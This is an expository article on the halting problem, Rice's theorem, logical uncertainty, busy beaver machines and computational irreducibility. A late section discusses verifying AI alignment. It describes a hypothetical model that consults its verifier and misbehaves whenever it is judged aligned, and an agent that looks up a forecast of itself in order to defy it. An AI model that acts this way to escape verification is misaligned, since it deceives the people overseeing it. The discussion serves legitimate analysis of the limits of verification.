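# Calibrated belief about what programs will do, given undecidability and computational irreducibility

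## Programs, halting and degrees of belief

A program is a finite text of instructions that, together with an input, fixes every step a machine takes. An ordinary program run twice on the same input does the same thing both times. Yet people are often unsure what a program will do, and they cannot always remove the doubt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Many programs also seem to be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their state after n steps with substantially less work than running the n steps.

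Undecidability and computational irreducibility don't prevent good guesses about what programs will do. Engineers have tools that prove that a device driver will always finish its work, and neural networks trained on code often give the right output of a short function without running it. Anyone who relies on such a guess has to decide how strongly to believe it. That takes concepts from both the theory of computation and probability theory, which don't fit together entirely smoothly.

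### A machine small enough to run by hand

Theorists usually state questions about programs in terms of a Turing machine, a device much simpler than any real computer. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its program is a transition table that gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state for each pair of current state and scanned symbol. The machine stops when it reaches a special state called the halting state. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that if any method can compute something, some Turing machine can too, so results about these machines apply to programs in any language.

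The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a four-state machine that adds two numbers. A block of n + 1 ones stands for n, and a single 0 separates the two blocks. The machine starts in state q1 on the leftmost 1.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | (never happens) | write 0, go right, enter q2 |
| q2 | write 1, go right, enter q3 | write 1, go right, stay in q2 |
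| q3 | write 0, go right, enter q4 | write 1, go left, stay in q3 |
| q4 | (never happens) | write 0, go right, halt |

The tape for adding 0 and 0 starts as 1 0 1. The run takes six steps, and bold type marks the square under the head after each step.

| Step | State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q1 | 1 | 0 | 0 **0** 1 |
| 2 | q2 | 0 | 1 | 0 1 **1** |
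| 3 | q3 | 1 | 1 | 0 **1** 1 |
| 4 | q3 | 1 | 1 | **0** 1 1 |
| 5 | q3 | 0 | 0 | 0 **1** 1 |
| 6 | q4 | 1 | 0 | 0 0 **1** |

A single 1 remains, which stands for 0, and the machine stops. A program halts on an input if it stops after finitely many steps, so this one halts on 0 + 0.

The same encyclopedia entry describes an even smaller machine that does not halt. Starting on a blank tape, the machine writes 0 in its first state, moves right and switches to its second state, where it writes 1, moves right and switches back to the first. It prints 0101 and so on forever, because no entry in its table leads to a halting state.

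### What waiting can settle

Anyone who watches a halting program for long enough will see it halt, but no amount of watching will show that a program runs forever. An observer who runs the 0101 machine for a billion steps without looking at its table knows only that it hasn't stopped yet, while someone who reads the table can be confident that it never will.

A long run without halting is often good evidence that a program will never halt, but it can mislead badly. The logarithmic integral is a smooth formula that estimates how many primes there are up to n. The estimate is too high for every n that anyone has tried, and Ramanujan thought it always would be. As Stephen Wolfram recounts in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the estimate is now known to fall below the true count somewhere before n = 10^317, although nobody has found an explicit case. So a program that tries n = 2, 3,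 4 and onward, and stops at the first n where the estimate is too low, does halt, even though nobody watching it run would have had any hint that it would.

One must also say which inputs are in question. Take this loop, in the language Python, with whole numbers of any size:

```
while x != 0:
    x = x - 2
```

Starting from x = 6, the program stops after three rounds. Starting from x = 7, x goes to 5, 3, 1, −1 and keeps decreasing forever, so the answer to "does it halt on all inputs?" is no. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), which tests language models on termination, uses this all-inputs form of the question. Trying inputs one after another cannot establish a yes, since there are infinitely many of them. Establishing a no takes only one bad input and a witness, which is machine-checkable evidence that the program runs forever on that input. Here a short witness is enough, because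 subtracting 2 keeps an odd number odd, so x never reaches 0, which is even.

### Credence, and why probability theory leaves no room for doubt here

Someone who has neither run a program to completion nor proved what it will do can still hold a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, about its behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard rules. It starts with a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual, and treats each proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. The rules are that no credence is negative, the whole set of possibilities gets credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of their credences.

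The rules work well for coins and weather, where the possibilities really differ, but they break down for programs. The adding machine's table implies that it halts on 0 + 0 at step six, so this is true in every possibility in which the machine has that table. Someone who knows the table must therefore give this claim credence 1 and every other account of the run credence 0. The same applies to a program whose run would take longer than the sun will last. There may be no finite deduction showing that a program never halts, but the claim that it never halts is also true in all possibilities or in none, provided that every possibility contains the ordinary whole numbers. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience: the theory describes only reasoners who already know every consequence of what they know.

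*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a digit of π to illustrate the problem. Suppose it is true that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies this claim, because a true statement of arithmetic follows from anything. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not anyone has computed it.

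This complaint dates back to at least 1967, when the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. A person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to obey the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The problem is worse under the usual betting argument for the probability rules, on which it is irrational to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose that a reasoner who has not run the adding machine has credence 0.5 that it stops within ten steps on 0 + 0, and so sells for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. A bookmaker who has worked through the machine's six steps can buy the ticket and be sure of winning. By that standard, the reasoner is irrational just for not having done the calculation.

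Some defenders of the theory reply that it states an ideal worth approaching even if nobody attains it. That may be right, but an ideal reasoner who already knows the answer cannot guide someone choosing between credences of 0.5 and 0.9. The ideal also does not account for how people properly change their minds. In 1915 Einstein derived from general relativity a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and he became more confident in general relativity. His confidence rose because he had learned what the theory implied, without any new observation. The standard rule for changing credences responds only to new evidence, so it cannot account for this change.

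The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that it helps much to revise the formalism so that necessary truths can have probabilities between 0 and 1. On this view, the reasoner has all the information but has not "put it together", and we lack a model of how reasoners store and retrieve what they know. But judging predictions about programs requires probabilities for the results of unfinished computations, whatever the underlying psychology turns out to be.

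This kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty. It concerns facts that logic or computation already fixes but that the reasoner has not yet worked out. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of whether the googolth digit of π (digit number 10^100) is odd, where 0.5 seems the natural credence. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise want a good reasoner to put about 10 percent on a far-off digit being a 7, if there is no efficient way to guess it. Such a reasoner is bounded, meaning that it has limited time and memory, but its credences can still be better or worse. For instance, they may or may not be calibrated, so that about a tenth of the claims it gives credence 0.1 turn out to be true.

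### Running a program and predicting it

A transition table is text, so one machine can take another machine's table as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which simulates any other machine step by step. An interpreter, such as the software that executes Python code, does the same job. If the program halts, the interpreter produces its exact result but takes at least as many steps as the program does.

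A program predictor is any method, trained or hand-built, that takes a program and gives an answer or a credence about its behavior. It need not run the program. For example, the adding machine takes 2n + 6 steps to add n and m, whatever m is. A predictor can therefore use one multiplication and one addition to find that adding a million to any number takes 2,000,006 steps. A method like this, which finds the result of a computation in far fewer steps than running it, is called a shortcut. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* includes Wolfram's example of a formula that gives the position of an idealized planet after a million revolutions without following it around.

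A learned program predictor is a neural network trained on examples. Some are trained on code only as text, while others are also trained on execution traces, which record which line ran and what values the variables then had. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters trained on traces, including those of more than 120 million Python functions. In a comparison of smaller models, adding traces to the training data raised the score from 44.6 to 73.9 percent on a test of predicting the output of short functions.

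Even a network trained on traces differs from an interpreter. Given the current state s and the next action a, an interpreter computes a single next state. A world model, as the survey *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) defines it, typically gives a conditional probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) over next states s′, and the most probable one may be wrong. Small errors add up over a long run. If each step were right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 128 steps of a run would be right only about 28 percent of the time.

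Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, examined errors that the Code World Model makes and an interpreter would not. In one test the model had to follow up to 128 successive reshufflings of the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64. Most of the errors came from writing down the wrong next line of code, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, accuracy was still 90 percent at 128 steps. Other errors had little to do with how hard the program was. The model got all 70 test programs right when they nested five simple functions on numbers, lists and other non-text data, but only 25 percent when the functions worked on strings of text, probably because of the way language models split text into chunks.

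Writing out a trace is also a way of running the program, and it has the same drawback. A long execution needs a long trace, and the model can reach its output limit before the end. It can instead try to predict the return value directly. The *CWM* report compares the two methods on short functions, where the final model got 87.7 percent right with the full trace and 58.1 percent with direct prediction. Reasoning in ordinary language did better than either, at 94.3 percent, but used more than twice as much text as the trace.

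Imitating an interpreter is not enough to predict whether a program halts, because every trace in the training data is finite and none shows a program running forever. A prediction that a program never stops must come from some form of reasoning about the code or from what similar programs do.

### Four questions to keep in view

Four examples will recur, because the obstacle to certainty is different in each.

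Running the loop above, which subtracts 2 until it reaches 0, would never show whether it ends when it starts from 7. But anyone who notices that the number stays odd can be practically certain at once that it does not end.

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all update together by one fixed rule. A cell with a white left neighbor becomes black exactly when it or its right neighbor is black, and a cell with a black left neighbor becomes black exactly when it and its right neighbor are both white. From a single black cell, with 1 for black, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, so the center column begins 1, 1, 0, 1. Finding the center cell's color after n steps by applying the rule to every cell takes about n² updates, or a trillion for a million steps. Wolfram has offered a prize for settling whether any method needs less than about n steps of work.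 Computers can do a trillion updates, and Wolfram has published the first billion values of the column. Someone who has not looked them up should still give a probability of about 0.5 that the center cell is black after a million steps. Of the first million center cells, 500,768 are black, and Wolfram reports in *A New Kind of Science* that the longest run of one color among them is 22 cells, both similar to what a million tosses of a fair coin would give.

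A cryptographic generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed, say 256 bits, into a long stream of bits. Anyone with the seed can run the generator and get the next bit almost instantly. Suppose a reasoner has the generator's code and its first thousand output bits, but not the seed. Almost certainly only one seed fits those bits, so the next bit already follows from what the reasoner knows. Finding that seed by trial would mean going through up to 2^256 candidates. If the design is sound, the stream is pseudorandom, which means that no test within a realistic computing budget can distinguish it from coin flips. A reasoner with such a budget can then do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 to the next bit being 1, despite having enough information to determine it.

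Nobody has settled whether Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine, ever halts. Its whole table has twelve entries and it starts on a blank tape, so both the program and its input are fully known. If it halts, a long enough run will show this, though no one can say how long that run must be. If it never halts, only a proof could show that.

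## Which questions about programs no method can always answer

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if one algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. Doubt about a decidable question remains only because the calculation takes time and effort. If a question is undecidable, every method fails on some programs, though these may not be programs that anyone cares about.

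### Turing's argument in its modern form

Suppose someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns an answer, and that returns True exactly when program p halts on input x. Anyone could then write this:

```
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass
    else:
        return
```

Here `halts(p, p)` predicts whether p halts when given its own text as input. The program q loops forever if p would halt on that input, and stops if p would not.

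Suppose we run q on its own text. If `halts(q, q)` is True, q enters the endless loop, and if it is False, q returns at once, so the answer is wrong either way. The same construction shows that any other function in place of `halts` would also fail, so no correct version of `halts` exists.

The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so it applies to a theorem prover or a neural network. But each candidate for `halts` has its own q, and a different method may well be right about that q. Undecidability is a property of questions about infinitely many programs, not of a single program with a single input. The correct answer to whether Antihydra halts is either "yes" or "no", so one of two very short algorithms prints it, even though nobody knows which.

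Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur there. Turing's machines were supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no method can always determine whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, or whether it ever prints a given symbol. The question about a given symbol is easy to convert into one about halting, and vice versa, so Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit. In 1952 Stephen Kleene gave a self-referential argument like the one above, and in 1958 Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem".

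### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program computes, meaning which inputs it halts on and what it then outputs. "Outputs 7 on some input" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than a hundred lines" is not, because it depends on how the program is written. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that every semantic property is undecidable unless it is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.

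The proof is a reduction: it turns any method for deciding the property into a method for deciding halting. Take the example of 7, and suppose someone wants to know whether a program M halts on input i. They can write a new program around M:

```
def wrapped(x):
    M(i)
    return 7
```

This program ignores its input x and throws away M's output. If M halts on i, `wrapped` outputs 7 on every input. If M runs forever on i, `wrapped` never reaches its last line, so it outputs nothing. Anyone who could always tell whether a program ever outputs 7 could therefore also tell whether M halts on i, for any M and i, which Turing's argument rules out.

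To prove the general case, let P be any nontrivial semantic property, and suppose first that a program that loops forever on every input lacks P. Because P is nontrivial, some program G has it. Let the last line of `wrapped` now be `return G(x)`. If M halts on i, `wrapped` computes what G computes, so it has P. Otherwise `wrapped` loops forever on every input, so it lacks P. A method for deciding P would therefore decide whether M halts on i. If the looping program has P instead, the same argument applies to the property "lacks P", which any method for deciding P would also decide.

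The theorem covers almost everything one might want to know about a program's results, such as whether it ever returns a negative number or whether it sorts every list correctly. But it rules out only a method that works for every program, as Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. People have proved that particular programs sort correctly.

### Questions that escape

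Properties of a program's text are often decidable. Fox's example is whether a Turing machine has n states, which anyone can find by counting. But some questions that involve the text are undecidable, such as whether a program ever reaches line 10. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this question because reordering a program's lines can change the answer without changing what the program does, so the property isn't semantic. The question can still be proved undecidable by a reduction from the halting problem, as in the proof of Rice's theorem. If line 9 runs M(i), the program reaches line 10 only if M halts on i.

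A time limit makes a question decidable if the input is fixed. We can find out whether a program halts on a given input within a million steps by running it for a million steps, and we can do the same for each input in a finite list. This doesn't work for all possible inputs, even if each has its own time limit. Given a program M and an input i, we can build a program M′ that reads its own input one character at a time and carries out one step of M on i for each character. If M has halted by the end of that input, M′ loops forever; otherwise, it stops. M′ therefore finishes promptly on every input exactly when M runs forever on i. No method can always tell whether M runs forever on i, so no method can always tell whether a program keeps to a time limit that grows with the length of its input.

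Limited memory also makes halting decidable. A program with b bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the code, can be in at most 2^b different states. If it receives no further input, each state determines the next. After 2^b steps it has either halted or repeated a state, and if it has repeated a state, it will cycle forever. The loop that subtracts 2 until it reaches 0 does this when it starts at 7 and uses eight-bit numbers, where 1 − 2 wraps around to 255. It goes through 5, 3, 1, 255, 253 and so on, and returns to 7 after 128 rounds.

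Real computers have finite memory, so in principle we can decide whether a program halts by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. In practice this is hopeless for all but the smallest memories, since even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 states.

### The diagonal argument against credences

Turing's argument shows that any method that always answers yes or no is wrong about some programs. A program predictor that gives credences can hedge, but hedging only partly avoids the problem.

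Let c be any computable function that takes the text of a program and always returns a number between 0 and 1, as a credence that the program halts. Then build this program, D:

```
def D():
    if c(text_of_D) <= 0.5:
        return
    while True: pass
```

D needs its own text to compute the credence that c assigns to D halting. A theorem of Kleene's guarantees that D can obtain this text, just as a program can be written to print itself. D halts if the credence is at most 1/2 and loops forever otherwise.

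| Credence c(D) that D halts | What D does | Credence that c gives to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | halts | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | halts | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | runs forever | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | runs forever | 0.01 |

Whatever c is, it gives the truth about D a credence of at most 1/2, which is no better than knowing nothing, and the more confident it is, the worse it does. Hedging doesn't make c calibrated on programs of this kind either. Adding comments to D produces infinitely many variants, each of which applies c to its own text. A variant halts if c's credence that it halts is 1/2 or less, and runs forever otherwise, so no credence that c gives these variants matches the fraction that halt. c can still be well calibrated on a broader class of programs if such variants are rare in it. For this kind of self-reference, the credences of logical inductors, algorithms that no efficient betting strategy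 can exploit without limit, settle close to the threshold.

Ordinary programs, such as sorting routines and device drivers, are nothing like D. D has to contain c, and if c is a neural network, this includes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Code World Model has 32 billion weights, so at two bytes each, a D built for that model would take up about 64 gigabytes. D also takes longer to run than c takes to make its prediction, because D computes that prediction first. Antihydra, with its twelve table entries, is too small to contain a predictor.

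The same reasoning gives a rough limit on what a predictor of a given size can do. If c is n bits long, D is only slightly longer, so a predictor that leans the right way on every program up to some length must be at least about that long itself. A predictor that is right about all shorter programs does exist. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so the number of them that halt, H, takes only about n bits to write down. A predictor with H built into it can run all these programs in parallel until H of them have halted, then conclude that the rest never will. For programs much shorter than the predictor, the obstacles are therefore that nobody has a general way to find H and that the computation would take extremely long, not self-reference.

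The exception is a program that can use the predictor without containing it. Malware can run a virus scanner on itself and then act based on the result, and an AI agent with network access can look up a forecast of its own behavior. Publishing a predictor also makes it easy for others to write D.

### Being right in the end without knowing it

One procedure eventually settles on the right answer to whether any given program halts. It runs the program, outputs "no" while the program is running, and switches permanently to "yes" if the program halts, so it changes its answer at most once. For the machine that adds 0 and 0, the answer is wrong for five steps and right from the sixth. For a program that never halts, the answer is right from the start.

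Credences can converge in the same way. Suppose a reasoner's credence that a program will halt is 1/(t + 2) after t steps without halting, and 1 once the program has halted. This credence starts at 1/2, then reaches 1 if the program halts and approaches 0 if it never does.

The reasoner has no sign that the current answer is final. If a computable function gave, for each program, a step by which the answer was sure to have settled, one could decide halting by running the program to that step and reading off the answer, which is impossible. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. BB(5) is 47,176,870, so such a machine with five states that is still running after that many steps will never halt. No computable function is at least BB(n) for every n, because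 running each n-state machine for the number of steps it gave would decide whether the machine halts.

It is harder still to tell whether a program halts on all inputs. No procedure can always settle on the right answer, even with no limit on how many times it may change its guess. The proof starts with the question of whether a program prints infinitely many digits. Let g be any procedure that makes a sequence of guesses about this. We can build a program E that computes g's successive guesses about E itself and prints a digit each time the guess is "finitely many". If the guesses settle on "finitely many", E prints infinitely many digits. If they settle on "infinitely many", E eventually stops printing. So g never settles on the right answer for E.

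The same holds for whether a program halts on all inputs. Let F be a program that takes a number n, runs E until E has printed n digits, and then halts. F halts on every input exactly when E prints infinitely many digits. So a procedure that always converged to the right answer about halting on all inputs would also converge to the right answer about printing infinitely many digits, and no procedure does that. Halting on a single input is easier, because a procedure that answers "no" until the program halts, and "yes" from then on, always converges to the right answer. Whether a program prints infinitely many digits is the central question of Turing's 1936 paper, and Hamkins and Nenu note that it is strictly harder than the halting problem.

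### Machines that set theory cannot settle

A proof can show that a program never halts, but no theory can settle the question for every program if it proves only true claims about halting and a computer can check its proofs. If a theory did, a computer could decide whether any given program halts by searching through all possible proofs until it found one that the program halts or one that it doesn't, which is impossible because halting is undecidable.

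Every such program runs forever, because if it halted, a record of the run would prove that it halts. So a proof that ordinary mathematics cannot settle whether Antihydra halts would also show that Antihydra never halts.

Researchers have built explicit examples for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The idea is to write a machine that generates all of ZFC's proofs one by one and halts if it finds a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove that it does.

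BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* keeps a record of the smallest such machines. These are some of its entries:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 254 | October 13, 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | October 19, 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | October 21, 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

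Part of the trick is to search for contradictions in a theory that is simpler than ZFC but consistent exactly when ZFC is. Wade's machine uses a theory that omits the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity; regularity rules out, for example, sets that contain themselves. In notes by Ligocki and House, Matthew House explains that this works because any contradiction in ZFC can be translated, line by line, into a contradiction in the smaller theory. The theory behind the 230-state machine seems to need only a single axiom schema, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026).

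The older machines came from long, intricate programs. Shawn Ligocki writes in the same notes that nobody seemed to have formally verified any of them, including the smallest, which has 432 states. The 2016 machine also depends on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The 254-, 230- and 215-state machines come with proofs in Rocq, software that checks each step.

Mathematicians have determined whether each two-symbol Turing machine with up to five states halts when started on a blank tape, so the smallest one that ZFC cannot settle has at least six states. It has at most 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20. Nobody knows whether ZFC can settle Antihydra, a six-state machine.

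The difficulty of the mathematical problem a machine encodes is no sign that ZFC cannot settle whether the machine halts. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a machine with 4,888 states that halts exactly if there is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A counterexample would make the machine halt, and a proof of the conjecture in ZFC would show that it runs forever.

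Which programs can be proved to run forever also depends on the theory used. A second post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a machine with only 192 states that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. ZFC can prove that this machine runs forever, but Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, cannot.

Someone can still be confident that the 215-state machine runs forever. If they know how it works, they should be about as sure of this as they are that ZFC is consistent, and most people who rely on ZFC are very sure of that. They are sure because mathematicians have used ZFC for a long time without finding a contradiction, and because they understand what the axioms mean. These are good grounds for confidence, though they are not a proof in ZFC.

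### Rice's theorem and the alignment of AI models

An AI model is a program, and several authors have used Rice's theorem to argue that no method can always tell whether a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its designers intended. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, state the argument using a judge program J(i, o), which returns True if output o is acceptable for input i. A model counts as aligned if J returns True for its output on every input. Some programs meet this condition and others don't, and whether a program meets it depends only on what the program computes. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can correctly classify every model as aligned or not.

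For any given verifier, Melo and colleagues also describe a model that it would misjudge. The model runs the verifier on its own code, produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned", and otherwise behaves well. This is program D with a verifier in place of the credence function, and like D, it is peculiar in having to contain the program that misjudges it.

The argument is sound, but it only rules out a method that works on all programs. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models "will exhibit irreducible and unpredictable behavior". That doesn't follow, because a model that can run any program may still spend its time on tasks whose results are easy to predict.

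Fox raises a different objection, to a 2021 paper in which Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no method can always decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox argues that intelligence depends partly on speed, since we would hardly call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year over each reply. Intelligence is then a non-semantic property, which Rice's theorem does not cover. Fox is right about the theorem, but the question is probably undecidable anyway. We can modify a fast, intelligent program so that it carries out one step of M on i for each character it reads, as M′ did, and loops forever if M halts. The modified program is still intelligent if M runs forever, but useless on all long inputs if M halts. Unless a slight slowdown disqualifies a program from being intelligent, a method that could always recognize intelligence could therefore decide whether M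 halts on i.

Melo and colleagues leave open the possibility of aligned AI. They propose building systems whose properties are provable from the start, instead of testing arbitrary models. Such systems would combine components that provably have the desired property in ways that provably preserve it. A standard neural network already has one useful provable property. It always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle check its output on all 2^L inputs.

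Since that is far too many, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter instead. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and substitutes a harmless default if the output fails. The system then meets the judge's standard whatever the network does. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, though, and they acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

Loops threaten the guarantee because they may never end. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will. An agent puts a further loop around the model, and if that loop never ends, there may be no final output to judge. A counter that stops the system after a set number of steps does guarantee halting. Melo and colleagues also propose giving the system a goal that penalizes continued operation more and more, until stopping is always better than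 continuing. This is much weaker than a counter because it works only if the system pursues the goal it was given, which is what the verifier was supposed to establish.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting systems to finite memory and guaranteed halting is not enough. One can check any single finite system, but a system that rewrites itself may turn into a different one, so a guarantee would have to cover everything it might become. Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no method can always determine whether a statement of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", holds in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot's proof is another reduction from halting. For any machine M, one can write a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly if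 M halts, and that structure records the whole run. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change to itself.

These results count against a universal checker of self-modifying systems, which Melo and colleagues do not claim to have. A designer could still build a system that adopts a change only if it comes with a proof that the change is safe. Such a system would have to reject some safe changes because it couldn't prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards that as giving up generality, and holds that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. But a system that accepts only changes proven safe can keep changing, so requiring a guarantee may slow improvement without stopping it.

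Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that a decidable question may still be too hard to answer in practice, and that knowing a system will halt does not make it aligned. They would like designers to limit a system to about 2^80 steps, rather than the 2^1,000,000 states that a megabit of memory allows. At a trillion steps a second, even 2^80 steps would take about 38,000 years.

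## How much computing an exact prediction needs

Most questions people ask about real programs include a limit, such as whether a job will finish within an hour. Running the program for an hour settles that question, but another method may give the same answer with less computing.

### Predicting a run can take as long as the run

For some programs there is no cheaper method, as a variant of Turing's argument shows. Suppose someone has written a function `halts_within(p, x, T)` that always reports correctly whether program p halts on input x within T steps. Anyone could then write this, with a billion for T:

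```
def r(p):
    if halts_within(p, p, 10**9):
        while True: pass
    else:
        return
```

Suppose we run r on its own text. The function cannot return True, because r would then loop forever and the answer would be wrong. So it returns False, and r immediately stops. But False is correct only if r has used more than a billion steps by then, and nearly all of r's steps are the function's own. The function therefore takes about a billion steps to answer this question. The same argument works for any other T.

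The diagonal argument also applies to fast predictors that give credences. Suppose program D computes the predictor's credence that D halts within T steps, and then halts within T steps if and only if that credence is below 1/2. If the predictor needs fewer than T steps, its credence in what D actually does is at most 1/2.

So no general method needs much less computation than running the program. The computation needed is also large compared with the length of the question. Writing down a limit of a billion steps takes only 30 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of steps.

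The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, generalizes this. Let T(n) and t(n) be time limits for inputs of length n, where t(n) log t(n) grows more slowly than T(n) and T is time-constructible, meaning that a machine can count out T(n) steps in time proportional to T(n). Then some yes-or-no question can be answered in time proportional to T(n) but not in time proportional to t(n). For example, Turing machines with several tapes can answer some questions in about n³ steps but not in about n².

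The proof uses a program K that takes the text of a program p. K simulates p on that same text for up to T(n) steps and, if p has answered by then, gives the opposite answer. Suppose some p gives the same answers as K but needs only about t(n) steps. Simulating p multiplies the number of steps by at most about log t(n), so K can finish the simulation if p's text is long enough, and we can lengthen the text by adding comments. K then gives the opposite of p's answer, which contradicts the assumption that they give the same answers.

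K has to compute when to stop, so T must be time-constructible, as familiar limits such as n² and 2^n are. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin showed that the theorem fails without this condition. For some peculiar limits T, a machine allowed 2^T(n) steps can answer no more questions than one allowed T(n).

The physicist Seth Lloyd used the same reasoning to explain why people feel free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, quote his conclusion that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. This is true, but the argument proves it only with deciders that consult the predictor and then defy it. It does not show that predicting tomorrow's order takes long for someone who always orders the same breakfast.

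### Defining irreducibility

Computational irreducibility is a claim about programs, such as Rule 30, that nobody designed to make a predictor fail. Wolfram has suspected since the early 1980s that, for many systems, the work of finding out what they do can't be significantly reduced.

Krumm and Müller note that Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* illustrates computational irreducibility with examples but does not define it exactly. People often state it as the claim that one can reach a system's nth state only by going through all the earlier ones. The claim has to be about programs that work for every n, because for any single n there is a program that prints the nth state directly. It also has to ignore constant factors, because giving a Turing machine more symbols lets each step do more, which can make the machine several times faster.

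Zwirn and Delahaye raise a subtler difficulty in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). A program might compute a slightly altered version of each state in turn and correct only the last one. It would never go through the real intermediate states, but it would not be a shortcut either.

Their definition is meant to allow for this. Let E_n be the row of a cellular automaton after n steps. An enumerating program computes E_n by producing E_1, E_2 and so on in order. Let T(n) be the time the fastest such program takes, ignoring constant factors. A program *approximates* an enumerating program if, on its way to E_n, it produces data r_1, r_2 and so on in order, and a fixed translator can compute each E_i from r_i in F(i) steps, where F(n) grows more slowly than T(n)/n. The automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that computes E_n for all n approximates an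 enumerating program.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can be faster than an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor. Take any program M that computes every E_n. By the definition, M produces the data r_1, r_2, ..., so we can turn M into an enumerating program by running the translator on each of them. The resulting program enumerates all the rows, so it needs about T(n) steps. The n translations together take only a negligible fraction of those steps, so M itself must need about T(n).

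The definition seems too strict when the output is a whole row. For Rule 30, T(n) is about n², so the translator's time must grow more slowly than n. A row has 2n + 1 cells, so the translator can correct only a small part of it. Suppose a program stores every row with black and white swapped, and swaps only the last one back. This program is no shortcut, but it doesn't approximate an enumerating program either, so under the definition its existence would make Rule 30 reducible. The problem goes away if the output is only the color of the center cell, because the translator then has just one cell to swap. Krumm and Müller also find it unclear how many functions meet the definition, since it depends on many detailed choices.

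*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) revises the definition of computational irreducibility and distinguishes two ideas behind it: that no program finds the nth state faster than a step-by-step run does, and that every program must go through the earlier states. Only the first matters to someone who only wants the result sooner. It assumes that there is a fastest program to compare with, but Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have none, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster. Zwirn sets these problems aside as artificial.

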